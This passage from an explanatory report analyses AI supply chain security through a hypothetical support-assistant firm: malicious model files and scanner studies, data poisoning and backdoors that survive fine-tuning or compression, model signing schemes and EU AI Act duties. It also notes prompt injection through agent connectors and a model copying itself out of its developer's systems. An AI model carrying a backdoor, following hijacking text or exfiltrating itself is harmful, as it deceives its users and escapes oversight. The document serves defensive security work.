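The codes in the last column come from the NIST taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). They omit the prefix "NISTAML", so .023 is NISTAML.023, backdoor poisoning. Four parent entries group attacks by the attacker's aim: making a system unavailable (.01), corrupting its results (.02), extracting private information (.03) or getting around limits on its use (.04). The fifth, .05, covers supply chain attacks and is defined by how the attacker gets in rather than by aim. An engineer who reads "data poisoning" in the guide can use the codes to look up the main variants, the known defences and their limits.

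The mapping is least helpful for malicious code in model files, even though this danger has the most documented cases. Both of its entries in the table point to "part of" .05, and the only attack listed under .05 is model poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues covered only attacks that exploit the way models learn from data. A password stealer packed into a model file is ordinary malware and doesn't do this.

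The guide's other reference is ATLAS, a public collection of methods that attackers use against AI systems. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, publishes it. The agencies map the whole guide to a single ATLAS technique. MITRE's *AI Supply Chain Compromise* defines this technique as gaining initial access to a system through its AI-specific hardware, data, software or model. In some cases the attacker then needs further access to finish the attack.

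ATLAS also has narrower entries, such as MITRE's *Container Registry*, which covers the stores from which companies fetch container images. A container image packages a program with everything it needs to run, sometimes including a model. An attacker who can write to the store can replace an image and keep its name, so automated systems will fetch the replacement. If Helpwell used such a store, it should record the hash of each approved image as well as its name.

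### Advice for each component

The agencies consider prevention more effective than detection for data. They advise sending outside data first to isolated machines, where automated tools look for malicious content, signs of poisoning and watermarks, and moving it to internal systems only after it passes. Helpwell could do this with the support conversations its contractor cleaned. The tests would have a fair chance of finding a malicious file but a much smaller chance of finding a few conversations the contractor had subtly reworded. NCSC-NZ and its partners also suggest removing identifying details before training, so that less personal information is exposed if the model later leaks its training data.

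For models, the agencies recommend formats that hold only weights, or settings that refuse to load anything else, and write that these rarely have significant downsides. NIST's AI profile, by contrast, put safe serialisation under a low-priority task. Helpwell would then list in the registry the exact versions it had verified, tested and approved, and its servers would load no others. It would test each new version before listing it and repeat the tests over time. The agencies warn that a comparison with reference data is worthless if someone has tampered with that data too.

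Reproducible builds are the most ambitious proposal. A developer releases a model's ingredients and the instructions for combining them, and a user builds the model independently and checks that its hash matches the developer's. This would reveal any change made between training and release and let users examine the ingredients. It works for much conventional software. For a large language model, the user would need the complete training data and a lot of computing power, and even then the hashes might not match, because training on many processors often doesn't produce exactly the same numbers twice. Users can't reproduce Helpwell's base model because its developer keeps the data private.

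The agencies also suggest pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a downloaded model, since changing the weights can break up malware hidden in them. They acknowledge that this often reduces performance. Compression can also introduce harmful behavior, and Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a model that looked harmless at full precision became harmful after compression with a widely used method. They also cite cases of backdoors surviving fine-tuning. Helpwell should therefore test both the original model and the compressed version it will run.

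The advice on software and hardware is mostly conventional. The agencies tell engineers to check signatures, scan and test libraries, keep an SBOM and give each program only the permissions it needs. For hardware, they recommend accepting only signed drivers and firmware and managing machines over a separate network. Permissions matter more than their brief mention suggests. In the LiteLLM attack, for example, there was less to steal from a machine that held few passwords and keys.

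For outside services, the guide relies on contracts. Customers can use them to bar a supplier from training on their data, obtain the right to audit the supplier, require continuity of service, and set out who is responsible for each protection. The new version adds that suppliers should report vulnerabilities and incidents when they discover them, and that customers should ask for a bill of materials covering the AI components.

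In 2023, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners made suppliers responsible because customers could not see inside components. By 2026, NCSC-NZ and its partners were telling customers that effective risk management requires "full visibility" of the supply chain. They provide good questions for customers to ask, but Helpwell has little leverage to make the developer of a free model answer them.

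### How well safe formats and scanners work

Researchers have tested this advice mainly on pickle, Python's built-in method of saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions that a computer carries out to rebuild the saved object, and an attacker can include harmful ones. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, about 44.9% of them contained pickle files and 21% offered models only in that format.

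They also tested whether users could just turn on a safe setting. PyTorch, the most common software for building models, has a loader that accepts only a short list of approved functions. Of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle, 219 (15.4%) had at least one model the loader would reject, and people downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a month. Some libraries turn off the safe loader so their own models will work. The agencies are right that a developer releasing a new model gives up little by choosing a safe format, but a user who depends on an older model may have to do without it or accept the risk.

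*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle in only 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. This suggests that newer projects are moving away from it, although the two studies identified pickle files differently and Kellas and colleagues also counted older repositories. Large organisations, including OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, still published pickle models during the period.

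Safe formats also have limits. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports previously unknown flaws in loading methods, including some promoted as secure, and concludes that users should treat shared models as code, much as the agencies advised in 2023. A data-only format also does not protect a user who follows malicious instructions. The Mir2k models, for example, were in GGUF, and the attacker relied on people copying a command.

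The studies found that scanners can miss malicious models and flag harmless ones. Kellas and colleagues tested scanners on 252 harmless models and 84 malicious ones, some real and some made for the test, and the scanners missed some of the malicious ones. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models (25.1%). Another scanner, ModelScan, raised far fewer false alarms in the same comparison but could not scan about 30% of the files.

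Of the 8,859 pickle files in Qin and colleagues' sample that had a scan result, Hugging Face marked 5,840 safe, 2,998 "caution" and 21 unsafe. The researchers classed all 21 files marked unsafe as harmless. Users who see warnings on a third of popular files will probably learn to ignore the warnings.

Qin and colleagues built a better scanner, which follows a file's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, then judges their purpose from the context. In a test on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, it caught all the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of malicious files caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.966 out of 1, compared with 0.776 for the best existing scanner.

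That score depends on how common malicious files are, and they made up almost 9% of the test set. If one file in 10,000 were malicious, the new scanner would raise about 70 false alarms for every real one, which somebody could check, while PickleScan, at its measured rate, would raise about 2,500. The same team designed both the scanner and the test, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that new defences often appear very powerful until someone tries an attack the designers did not foresee.

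Kellas and colleagues instead made loading itself safer. Their tool analyses the source code of the library that produced a model, works out which operations a legitimate model from that library needs, and blocks everything else. It stopped all 84 malicious models and slowed loading by about 2.6%. It also refused about one harmless model in five. PyTorch's safe loader refused more, but this rate would still lead some users to turn the tool off.

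### Why poisoned data is harder to find

Even a perfect file scanner would miss a backdoor in a model's weights. To prevent one, developers have to keep poisoned documents out of the training data, even when there are very few of them. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents worked about as well on their largest model as on their smallest, where the documents made up 0.0035% of the training text.

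This result casts doubt on one of the defences in the 2025 advice. The NSA and its partners suggest adding enough clean data to outnumber a small set of poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. The largest model in the experiment was trained on about 22 times as much text as the smallest, almost all of it clean, but this did not protect it. The comparison is imperfect because the models also differed in size, and a larger model may learn rare patterns more easily. Still, dilution looks like a poor defence when the attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned documents rather than a fixed share of the training data.

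Filtering should help more, up to a point. One hundred documents were too few to create the backdoor, so a filter that removed 60% of the 250 would have stopped this attack. The attacker could respond by planting 625 documents, so that 250 would get through. A filter that removed 90% would raise the number to 2,500, which is more work but still possible on the open web. In practice, a filter tends to catch or miss similar documents together, so it may remove nearly all of the planted documents or almost none. The NSA and its partners call filtering at this scale "a best-effort endeavor" and decline to prescribe a method.

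Testing the finished model has a similar problem. The agencies advise watching for sudden changes in a system's accuracy, which may point to an attack, while slow decline more often means that the world has changed since the training data was collected. A backdoor causes neither until someone uses the trigger. The poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained scored as well as a clean one on general tests. Comparing the answers of several models, as the guide suggests, might reveal a difference, but only on an input that contains the trigger, and models trained on the same public text could share the same backdoor. The agencies also note that this method may be impractical for lower-risk systems.

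Vassilev and colleagues describe a mathematical construction for planting backdoors that no test could detect, although nobody has shown that it is practical. They also list two proposed defenses: looking inside a model for the features that represent a trigger, and catching triggers while the model is in use.

### Layered defence

The March guide from NCSC-NZ and its partners acknowledges that poisoning can be hard to detect, that malicious files still pass the checks on sharing platforms, and that choosing a reputable source does not remove all risk. It recommends defence in depth, which means using several protections so that an attack that gets past one may fail at the next.

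The idea is sound, but it depends on the protections failing for different reasons. If two scanners each missed one malicious file in ten and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would miss only one in a hundred. Scanners that look for similar lists of forbidden functions will do worse, since a file that gets past one is likely to get past the other. Helpwell would gain more by pairing a scanner with an isolated machine that holds no passwords and has no internet connection, because the machine would limit the damage even if no one recognised the attack.

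Most of the layers in the guide protect files. Quarantine, safe formats, hashes and scanners would all have let through a base model that its developer had unknowingly trained on poisoned text. The remaining defence is to limit what the model can do. Vassilev and colleagues recommend designing the application on the assumption that the model is untrusted. If Helpwell's assistant can look up only the current customer's order and cannot run commands, a malicious command produced by a backdoor would have no effect. The backdoor could still make the assistant give customers false answers, which monitoring might eventually catch.

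The guide's main practical weakness is that it does not rank its more than 20 measures, which range from checking a hash to training several models on different data. It leaves each organisation to set priorities through its own risk assessment. A bank has staff for that, but a firm of Helpwell's size would do well to start with measures that are cheap and don't depend on recognising an attack: weights-only files, fixed versions with recorded hashes, a first run on an isolated machine and tight permissions for the finished assistant.

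### Agents, connectors and open weights

Permissions matter more when a model can take actions as well as answer questions. In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies issued advice on agentic AI, systems in which a model carries out tasks through other software. The NSA issued separate advice that month on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. The March guide has only two sentences on such new protocols and treats them mainly as a complication for managing networks.

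Connectors add to the components that a buyer has to check. If Helpwell linked its assistant to a delivery company's MCP server, the company would supply tracking data and other text that the model reads, such as tool descriptions. Vassilev and colleagues count third-party plugins among the dependencies that AI adds to ordinary software, and warn that hostile text from an outside source can hijack an agent. Checking a hash would help little, because the delivery company can change its server without Helpwell downloading anything. Helpwell would have to rely on its contract with the company and on strict limits to what the assistant may do with the text.

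CISA's summer 2026 guide to open-source software treats open-weight models separately, for a good technical reason. Vassilev and colleagues point out that organisations may be unable to audit weights for vulnerabilities as they would code. A federal agency that applied its usual open-source checks to Helpwell's base model would look at the licence, the maintainers and the code that loads the model, but would learn almost nothing about how the model responds to a trigger.

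## CoSAI and other industry coalitions

NIST and the national cybersecurity agencies tell developers to sign their models, but mostly leave the file format, keys and software to others. At a September 2024 summit of software supply chain practitioners, one participant said that verifying who published a downloaded model, and that nobody had tampered with it, was still an open problem (*S3C2 Summit 2024-09*, 2025). Two industry coalitions have worked on this problem since then. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) publishes advice, and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) writes specifications and tools.

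### How CoSAI is run

CoSAI launched on 18 July 2024 at the Aspen Security Forum. Google's *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* describes a year of work to bring the coalition together before the launch. CoSAI's *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI* (2024) lists Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and PayPal as founding premier sponsors. Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco, Chainguard, Cohere, GenLab, OpenAI and Wiz joined as ordinary sponsors. CoSAI had 45 partner organisations by June 2025, according to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Welcomes Palo Alto Networks and Snyk* (2025), and Meta joined in February 2026.

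OASIS Open, an international standards body, hosts CoSAI. Under OASIS Open's (2022) rules for such projects, each sponsor may appoint one voting member of the governing board, and contributors get at least one seat. The board manages the technical agenda, votes on releases and decides whether to submit anything for approval as a standard. Employees of Google and Cisco chair CoSAI's board, and employees of IBM and Anthropic chair its technical steering committee. Any developer can join the technical work without paying. In its second year the steering committee added OWASP, the AI Alliance and the Cloud Security Alliance, none of which is an AI vendor.

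In its charter, CoSAI (2024) limits itself to security risks such as stolen models and poisoned data, and leaves out misinformation, bias and harmful content. It now has four workstreams. Workstream 1 covers the software supply chain for AI, and the others cover cyber defence, risk governance and AI agents. In the charter, CoSAI promised a first survey from each founding workstream by the end of 2024 and gave Workstream 1 the task of extending SLSA, an existing scheme for recording how software was built, to AI models.

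### The paper on supply chain risks

CoSAI's Workstream 1 published its survey, *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain*, in June 2025, about six months late. It divides the supply chain into data, models, applications and infrastructure, and covers both how a model is made and how it is later used. Its tables list countermeasures and likely consequences for each threat. It gives much of the same advice as the government agencies, such as to restrict access, record provenance, keep SBOMs and avoid file formats that can carry code.

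The paper gives a more specific example of what can go wrong during training. Developers usually mix their data sources in fixed proportions, for example 80% from highly trusted sources, 15% from news and 5% from forums. An insider who raised the share of forum posts would give any poisoned posts more influence without changing any documents, so the dataset hashes would still match. CoSAI therefore recommends keeping a cryptographic record of both the proportions and the data.

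Long training runs are also vulnerable through checkpoints, the copies of the unfinished model that developers save so they can resume after a failure. An insider could alter the latest checkpoint and then force a restart, so that the rest of training builds on the altered copy. Developers can prevent this by signing each checkpoint and verifying the signature before they resume. CoSAI also wants two people to review changes to the code that defines a model's architecture, because that code can contain a backdoor too.

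For a company like Helpwell, the paper recommends an inventory that covers the model, the filters on customers' questions, the database from which the assistant retrieves reference material, and every outside tool the assistant can use. CoSAI doesn't say which of these to document first. Its advice to executives is also rather general, and includes setting up governance teams and training leaders in AI. The governing board approved the paper with a note asking for a missing reference still in the text.

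### The paper on signing

CoSAI's board approved *Signing ML Artifacts* in September 2025. The paper notes that a model may pass through several companies and a public hub before anyone uses it, and that customers can rarely inspect how it was made. It therefore proposes that each producer make signed claims about its model and that each customer decide whose claims to believe.

An integrity claim ties a model's hash to the identity of the signer. In a provenance claim, the signer also states what process and inputs produced the model. A producer can sign other claims, such as a score on a safety test. Signing shows who made a claim, so customers can stop trusting a signer who turns out to have lied, but it doesn't make the claim true.

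CoSAI sets out three levels of maturity:

| Level | What the producer signs | What a customer can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic artifact integrity | The finished model | Who signed it, and whether it has changed since |
| 2. Signature chaining and lineage | The model and its links to earlier models and other dependencies | Which signed components it came from |
| 3. Structured attestations | Detailed records of development, properties and compliance | Whether it meets the customer's own rules, using automated checks |

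Producers should sign a model as soon as possible after creating it, and at the latest when they store it in a hub. Anyone who fine-tunes or compresses the model should sign the new version. Hubs should check signatures on the models they receive. Customers should decide in advance which signers they accept, then verify the model after download and again just before loading it. Helpwell would verify its base model, sign its fine-tuned version and, to reach level 2, link the two signatures.

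The levels are too loosely defined to use in a contract, because CoSAI describes each one briefly but gives no test of whether a company has reached it. In its summer 2026 review, CoSAI (2026) listed a fuller "Artifact Integrity Maturity Model" as coming soon, but it had apparently not published one by early December.

The paper also overstates some benefits of signing. CoSAI writes that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures". A signature has no such legal effect, and it could help an injured customer prove which company released the model. CoSAI also says that signing completely eliminates the risk of a hub altering a model. That is true only if customers verify the signature themselves and know who should have signed. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* lets users leave the check to the hub, but users who do so have to trust the hub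 again.

### OpenSSF's signing format

CoSAI recommends the OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS), which OpenSSF (2025) released on 25 June 2025. OpenSSF, a Linux Foundation project that works on open-source software security, had released version 1.0 of a free model-signing library in April.

A model often consists of many files, including weights, configuration and the tokeniser, which splits text into pieces that the model can process. OMS puts the hashes of all the files into one list and signs the list, so customers have only one signature to check and can easily notice a missing file. The signature sits in its own file, so the method works with any model format. To verify a download, the customer's software checks the signature and then each hash on the list. It can hash several files at once, which saves time when a model takes up hundreds of gigabytes.

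Publishers can sign with a key or certificate they already have, or use Sigstore, a free signing service. With Sigstore, a publisher logs in through an existing account, such as one on GitHub, and receives a short-lived certificate. Sigstore then records the signature in a public log. The publisher has no permanent key to steal, but an attacker who takes over the account can still sign as the publisher.

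### SLSA's build levels

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa") covers how a file was produced. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), a SLSA provenance record identifies the system that built the software, the instructions and settings it used, and the hashes of its components.

SLSA began in 2021 with four levels. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes them as ranging from a basic record of the build to a sealed-off build with review by two people. A 2023 revision reduced the build scale to three levels. At level 1, a record of the build exists. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record, so it no longer comes from the developer's laptop. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the developer's build steps, which makes a false record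 much harder to produce.

Google (2023) proposed treating a training run as a build, with a record of what went into the model. Unlike a signature, this record would let Helpwell check whether its base model had used a public dataset that was later found to be poisoned. The record would not reveal poisoning that nobody had found, and SLSA does not cover the file's route from the build service to the customer. CoSAI has made little visible progress on adapting SLSA to models. In June 2025, almost a year after making this a founding task, it still described the subject as something it expected to review.

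### Limits of a signed model

Like a matching hash, a valid signature on the complete release would show Helpwell that it had the developer's files, but not whether the training data was clean. CoSAI acknowledges that signing by itself does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Signing also does not help when the publisher is the attacker, as with the Mir2k models. Signatures protect users who know which publisher they want, but not those browsing for any model that works.

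Signing only part of a release leaves another gap. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) demonstrates an attack on releases in which the publisher had signed the weights but not the accompanying templates and settings. Signing the whole release and verifying it at the time of use would have stopped the attack, but according to the paper, publishers on open hubs rarely do this because they treat templates as code that anyone may adjust.

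Many people also run a different file from the one the developer signed. Full-size models need a lot of memory, so volunteers and companies publish compressed copies. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of such copies on Hugging Face to see whether an outsider could repeat the compression from the original weights and get exactly the same file. None of the repositories recorded enough about the software environment for a dependable check. For 148 of them, this was the only thing missing.

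The remedy seems to take little extra work. Liu and Tsai repeated the compression for four repositories. After filling in details missing from the publisher's pages, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor. One compiler setting made the results agree across the machines in their main test, with a negligible loss of quality. Whoever compressed the model would have to list the inputs and settings as well as sign the copy, so that others could repeat the work. A signature alone would not be enough, since a dishonest signer could sign a version with a backdoor.

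### How many models carry signatures

Measured adoption of signing on public hubs is very low, though the figures are old. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) reports signed changes in 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories, or 0.21%. Only two verified organisations had any such repositories. A later study, *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), put valid signatures on Hugging Face below 2%, while registries that required signing had them on nearly everything.

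Both studies predate OMS and cover signatures on individual repository changes, not on finished models. Nobody appears to have published a count of OMS signatures on Hugging Face.

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has put an OMS signature on every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog. OpenSSF has also worked with Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing models and datasets, on a prototype that signs models automatically when their authors upload them. OpenSSF describes this as a way to add signatures without changing how people publish. Automatic signing should quickly increase the number of signed models, but a signature made at upload cannot reveal tampering between training and upload, so CoSAI wants developers to sign earlier.

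The 2024 comparison also covered signing rates before and after the SolarWinds attack, Executive Order 14028 and the launch of SLSA. The registries' own rules had more influence than any of these events. A signature requirement at Hugging Face would therefore probably increase signing more than another advisory would, though it would burden hobbyists and could lead them to sign without understanding what they were vouching for.

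### Links with official documents

Industry groups draw heavily on government texts. CoSAI says that Workstream 1 builds on SLSA and NIST's SSDF, and in its risk paper it recommends NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to companies that run their own hardware. In October 2026, OpenSSF (2026) presented a project on attestations as a way to meet the due diligence duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The following month, OpenSSF's *From Sigstore to CRA Readiness* (2026) described how the open-source project Sylva was using Sigstore, SLSA and a guide to the Act.

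Government guidance cites the coalitions' work less often than the reverse. The NSA and CISA described SLSA in a 2022 guide for software developers, but official texts that cite CoSAI's papers are hard to find. NIST's AI profile calls for hashes or digital signatures without specifying a format. OMS came out 11 months after that profile and a month after the NSA's advice on training data, so neither could have named it. Until an official text specifies a format, each customer has to choose one. For example, Helpwell's federal customer could contractually require Helpwell to deliver an OMS signature covering every file.

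### Whether vendors should write the rules

CoSAI's structure gives some support to the criticism that large vendors write industry standards to suit themselves. Sponsors hold most of the votes on what CoSAI publishes. Its approach to the supply chain closely follows earlier work at Google. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* explains how Google adapted SLSA, Sigstore and an internal system to AI. Members can also donate their own frameworks, as Google did in 2025 and Cisco in 2026. The signing paper has three editors from Google and NVIDIA, recommends a format that both companies helped create, and includes a favourable account of NVIDIA's experience with it.

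The Open Secure AI Alliance, a newer Linux Foundation project, aims to build and share tools for defenders. Its *AI security has to be built in the open* calls open models and weights foundational to secure AI, a view that companies selling access to closed models would be unlikely to share.

The main argument for industry's role is practical. Somebody has to decide how to hash a model of several hundred gigabytes and where to put the signature, and the engineers who run large model hubs know these problems best. CoSAI also publishes its documents and code under open licences, so a competitor or a government can copy and change them. Two of the signing paper's five editors work for Thomson Reuters, whose main business is not selling AI models.

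The critics have little reason to object to OMS itself, because the format seems unlikely to shut out competitors. The tools are free, a small developer can use them with a few commands, and publishers can use their own keys without depending on Google or NVIDIA.

The choice of what to standardise deserves more suspicion. A developer can reach level 1 of CoSAI's scale without revealing anything about its training data, which is where poisoning is hardest for customers to detect. CoSAI's risk paper recommends a detailed list of data sources that outsiders could audit, so its members have not ignored the issue. But signatures got a detailed format first, and they require little effort from large developers and expose none of their secrets.

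Both CoSAI papers are also outside OASIS's formal standards track, and sponsors appoint most members of the board that would decide whether to submit them for approval. Governments can adopt the signing format without waiting for that board, but they will probably have to write their own requirement if they want developers to disclose more about training data.

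## The EU AI Act's duties on models and components

The EU already requires some disclosure about training data under its AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The European Parliament and Council amended it in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Act has separate rules for AI systems, the finished products that people use, and for the general-purpose AI models inside many of them. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that puts a system or model on the market under its own name. Deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work, have fewer duties.

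Helpwell is the provider of its support assistant, and the online shops are deployers. The Act's security rules for AI systems apply only to high-risk ones. Some of these are safety components of products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. Others serve purposes listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, exam marking and recruitment. A support assistant is in neither group, so Helpwell mainly has to make sure customers know they are talking to a machine. If Helpwell used the same base model for a second product that ranks job applicants, that product would be high-risk.

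### Poisoned data and pretrained components

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Machine learning researchers use "robustness" to mean resistance to both accidents and attacks, according to *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), but Article 15 covers errors and faults in paragraph 4 and attacks in paragraph 5.

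Paragraph 5, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, is the most relevant to the supply chain. Providers must make their systems resilient against outsiders who try to change how the systems behave. Where appropriate, they must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data ("data poisoning") or on "pre-trained components used in training" ("model poisoning"). The measures also cover inputs designed to fool a model, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model itself.

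Helpwell's base model is a pretrained component because the firm's fine-tuning starts from it. Helpwell would therefore have to deal with the risk of a poisoned base model even though it cannot inspect the training data. It could rely on the words "where appropriate" to argue that no dependable method exists for finding a backdoor in the weights, and an authority might accept that. The authority could still ask why Helpwell had not tested the model in isolation or limited what the finished product could do.

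The wording fits some cases badly. A firm that used a downloaded model without further training would not be using it "in training", although the general duty of resilience would still apply. The paragraph also concerns "unauthorised third parties", which is an odd description of a developer that puts a backdoor in its own model.

### The technical file

Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk system to prepare the technical documentation set out in Annex IV before selling the system. The provider must describe any pretrained systems or tools it took from others and how it used, integrated or modified them. It must explain how the software components build on one another, where the training data came from, and how that data was selected, labelled and cleaned. It must also describe the cybersecurity measures and include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Much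 of this overlaps with an SBOM for AI.

For the recruitment product, Helpwell would have to identify the base model and describe the contractor's work on the fine-tuning data. It could say little about the base model's training data beyond what the developer had disclosed. The file is for authorities and official assessors, so the shops would have no right to see it. Providers of recruitment systems also assess their own compliance, so the file might go unread outside Helpwell unless an authority asked for it.

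Small and medium-sized companies may supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which the Commission must design and assessors must accept. The original Act gave them this option, and the 2026 amendments extended it to "small mid-caps", companies just above that size. The form would save Helpwell work, but its usefulness as a record of components will depend on how much detail the Commission asks for.

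### Written agreements with suppliers

A provider can document and secure a component only if its supplier cooperates. Article 25(4) therefore requires the provider of a high-risk system and each supplier of a model, tool, service, component or process to make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that this rule extends the Act beyond operators of high-risk systems to input suppliers. Unlike the original, the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page explicitly names AI models. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, may publish voluntary contract terms for these agreements.

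Suppliers who offer components to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt. The maintainers of LiteLLM, for example, would not have to sign anything with Helpwell. *Recital 89*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, only encourages such developers to publish documentation such as model cards, which describe a model's uses and limits.

The exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models. The developer of Helpwell's base model would need an agreement with Helpwell for the recruitment product, even though it gives the model away. A developer probably could not negotiate with thousands of anonymous downloaders. A licence might serve as the agreement if it set out the required information and help, but free licences usually include neither. Since the duty applies to both sides, Helpwell might have to switch to a model whose developer would sign. That would give developers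 a commercial reason to cooperate, which they lack when Helpwell has only a request to make.

Lawmakers also allowed fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaking this rule. The cap is whichever figure is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones, so a firm with a turnover of €4 million would risk at most €120,000. The new clause covers "providers and operators". The Act defines an operator as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor, and Helpwell's data-cleaning contractor is none of these. Read literally, the clause would let an authority fine Helpwell for a missing agreement, but not the contractor.

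Article 25 also covers customers who change a system's purpose. If a shop reconfigured the support assistant to screen job applicants, it would become the provider of a high-risk system. Helpwell would then have to give the shop technical documentation, warn it of known limitations and failures, and allow access for testing. Helpwell can avoid these duties by clearly stating in advance that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system, and most vendors will probably do so.

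### What model developers must disclose

The rules for general-purpose models apply whether or not anyone builds a high-risk system with them. The European Commission considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Article 53 gives its provider four tasks:

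| Task | Who receives the result | Free and open-source models |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation under Annex XI | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | Exempt |
| Information for downstream firms under Annex XII | Companies that build the model into their systems | Exempt |
| A policy on complying with EU copyright law | No fixed recipient | Not exempt |
| A summary of the training content | The public | Not exempt |

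Annex XII covers the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters, licence and acceptable uses, as well as the software and other technical means needed to integrate it. Developers must also tell downstream firms the type and provenance of the training data and how they curated it, where applicable. Annex XI requires more, including how the developer obtained and selected the data, how it checked for unsuitable sources, and how much computing power it used. Companies that sign the 2025 Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, agree to answer downstream firms' requests for further necessary information within 14 days in ordinary cases.

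Helpwell would probably receive none of this. A developer qualifies for the exemption if its licence lets anyone use, modify and share the model and it publishes the weights, the architecture and information on use. It can keep the training data and code private, as Helpwell's supplier does. In its guidelines, the Commission rules out licences that limit a model to research or cap the number of users. The exemption also doesn't apply to models that pose systemic risk. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists this exemption alongside the one for component suppliers, but the two differ. A free general-purpose model can be exempt from Annex XII and still need a written agreement under Article 25.

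The exemption is defensible because a hobbyist or university that publishes a model earns nothing from it and has no staff to write documentation for strangers, and because anyone can study the published weights. The argument is weaker for security, since studying the weights rarely reveals whether the training data was poisoned.

The public summary is then Helpwell's main source of information. In the Commission's template, developers name their main public datasets and list the internet domains from which they scraped the most text, generally the top 10%. If researchers discovered that someone had poisoned a dataset, Helpwell could check whether its base model was trained on it. Domain names would be much less useful, because they don't show which pages the developer collected or when. The list could also help attackers choose websites to target before the developer trains its next model.

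### Security for the most powerful models

The duty to secure a model is in Article 55, not Article 53, and applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can also designate other models. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

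The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice describes this last duty in more detail. A company that signs it defines a security goal by stating which attackers it intends to withstand, including outsiders without state backing and its own insiders. It then adopts the protections listed in the chapter or others that achieve the same aims. To protect unreleased weights, it keeps a register of every device that stores them, encrypts the weights, and restricts and monitors access to them.

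The Code calls on the company to guard against insiders by checking the backgrounds of employees and contractors who could read or change the weights, training staff to recognise and report threats, and checking training data for signs of tampering. The Code also treats the model as a possible insider, and calls for sandboxes to stop it from copying itself out of the company's systems.

These measures mainly address theft. They also make tampering harder by restricting access to the weights, but they give customers no way to check the copy they receive. The Code's protections for a model's weights also end once the developer publishes them, even though someone could still tamper with them after that.

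Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined in July 2025. The European Parliament and Council note that, unlike harmonised standards, codes of practice do not create a presumption of compliance, although providers may rely on a code the Commission has assessed as adequate. A company that does not sign must show the AI Office by other means that its security is adequate.

### When fine-tuning makes a firm a model provider

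Helpwell changes its base model, so it may have become the provider of a new one. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), it has if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission presumes such an effect if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

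The annex to the guidelines, which European Commission (2025) reproduces with the full text, offers one method based on the hardware and another based on the model's architecture. For a typical language model, the second comes to about six operations for each weight and each token, a token being a word or piece of a word. Suppose Helpwell's base model has 8 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

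6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

The threshold is a third of this, or 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Now suppose that Helpwell has 50,000 old support conversations of 800 tokens each and goes through them three times. That makes 120 million tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.2 × 10⁸) ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

Helpwell is below the threshold by a factor of about 42,000. To cross it, the firm would need to train on 5 trillion tokens.

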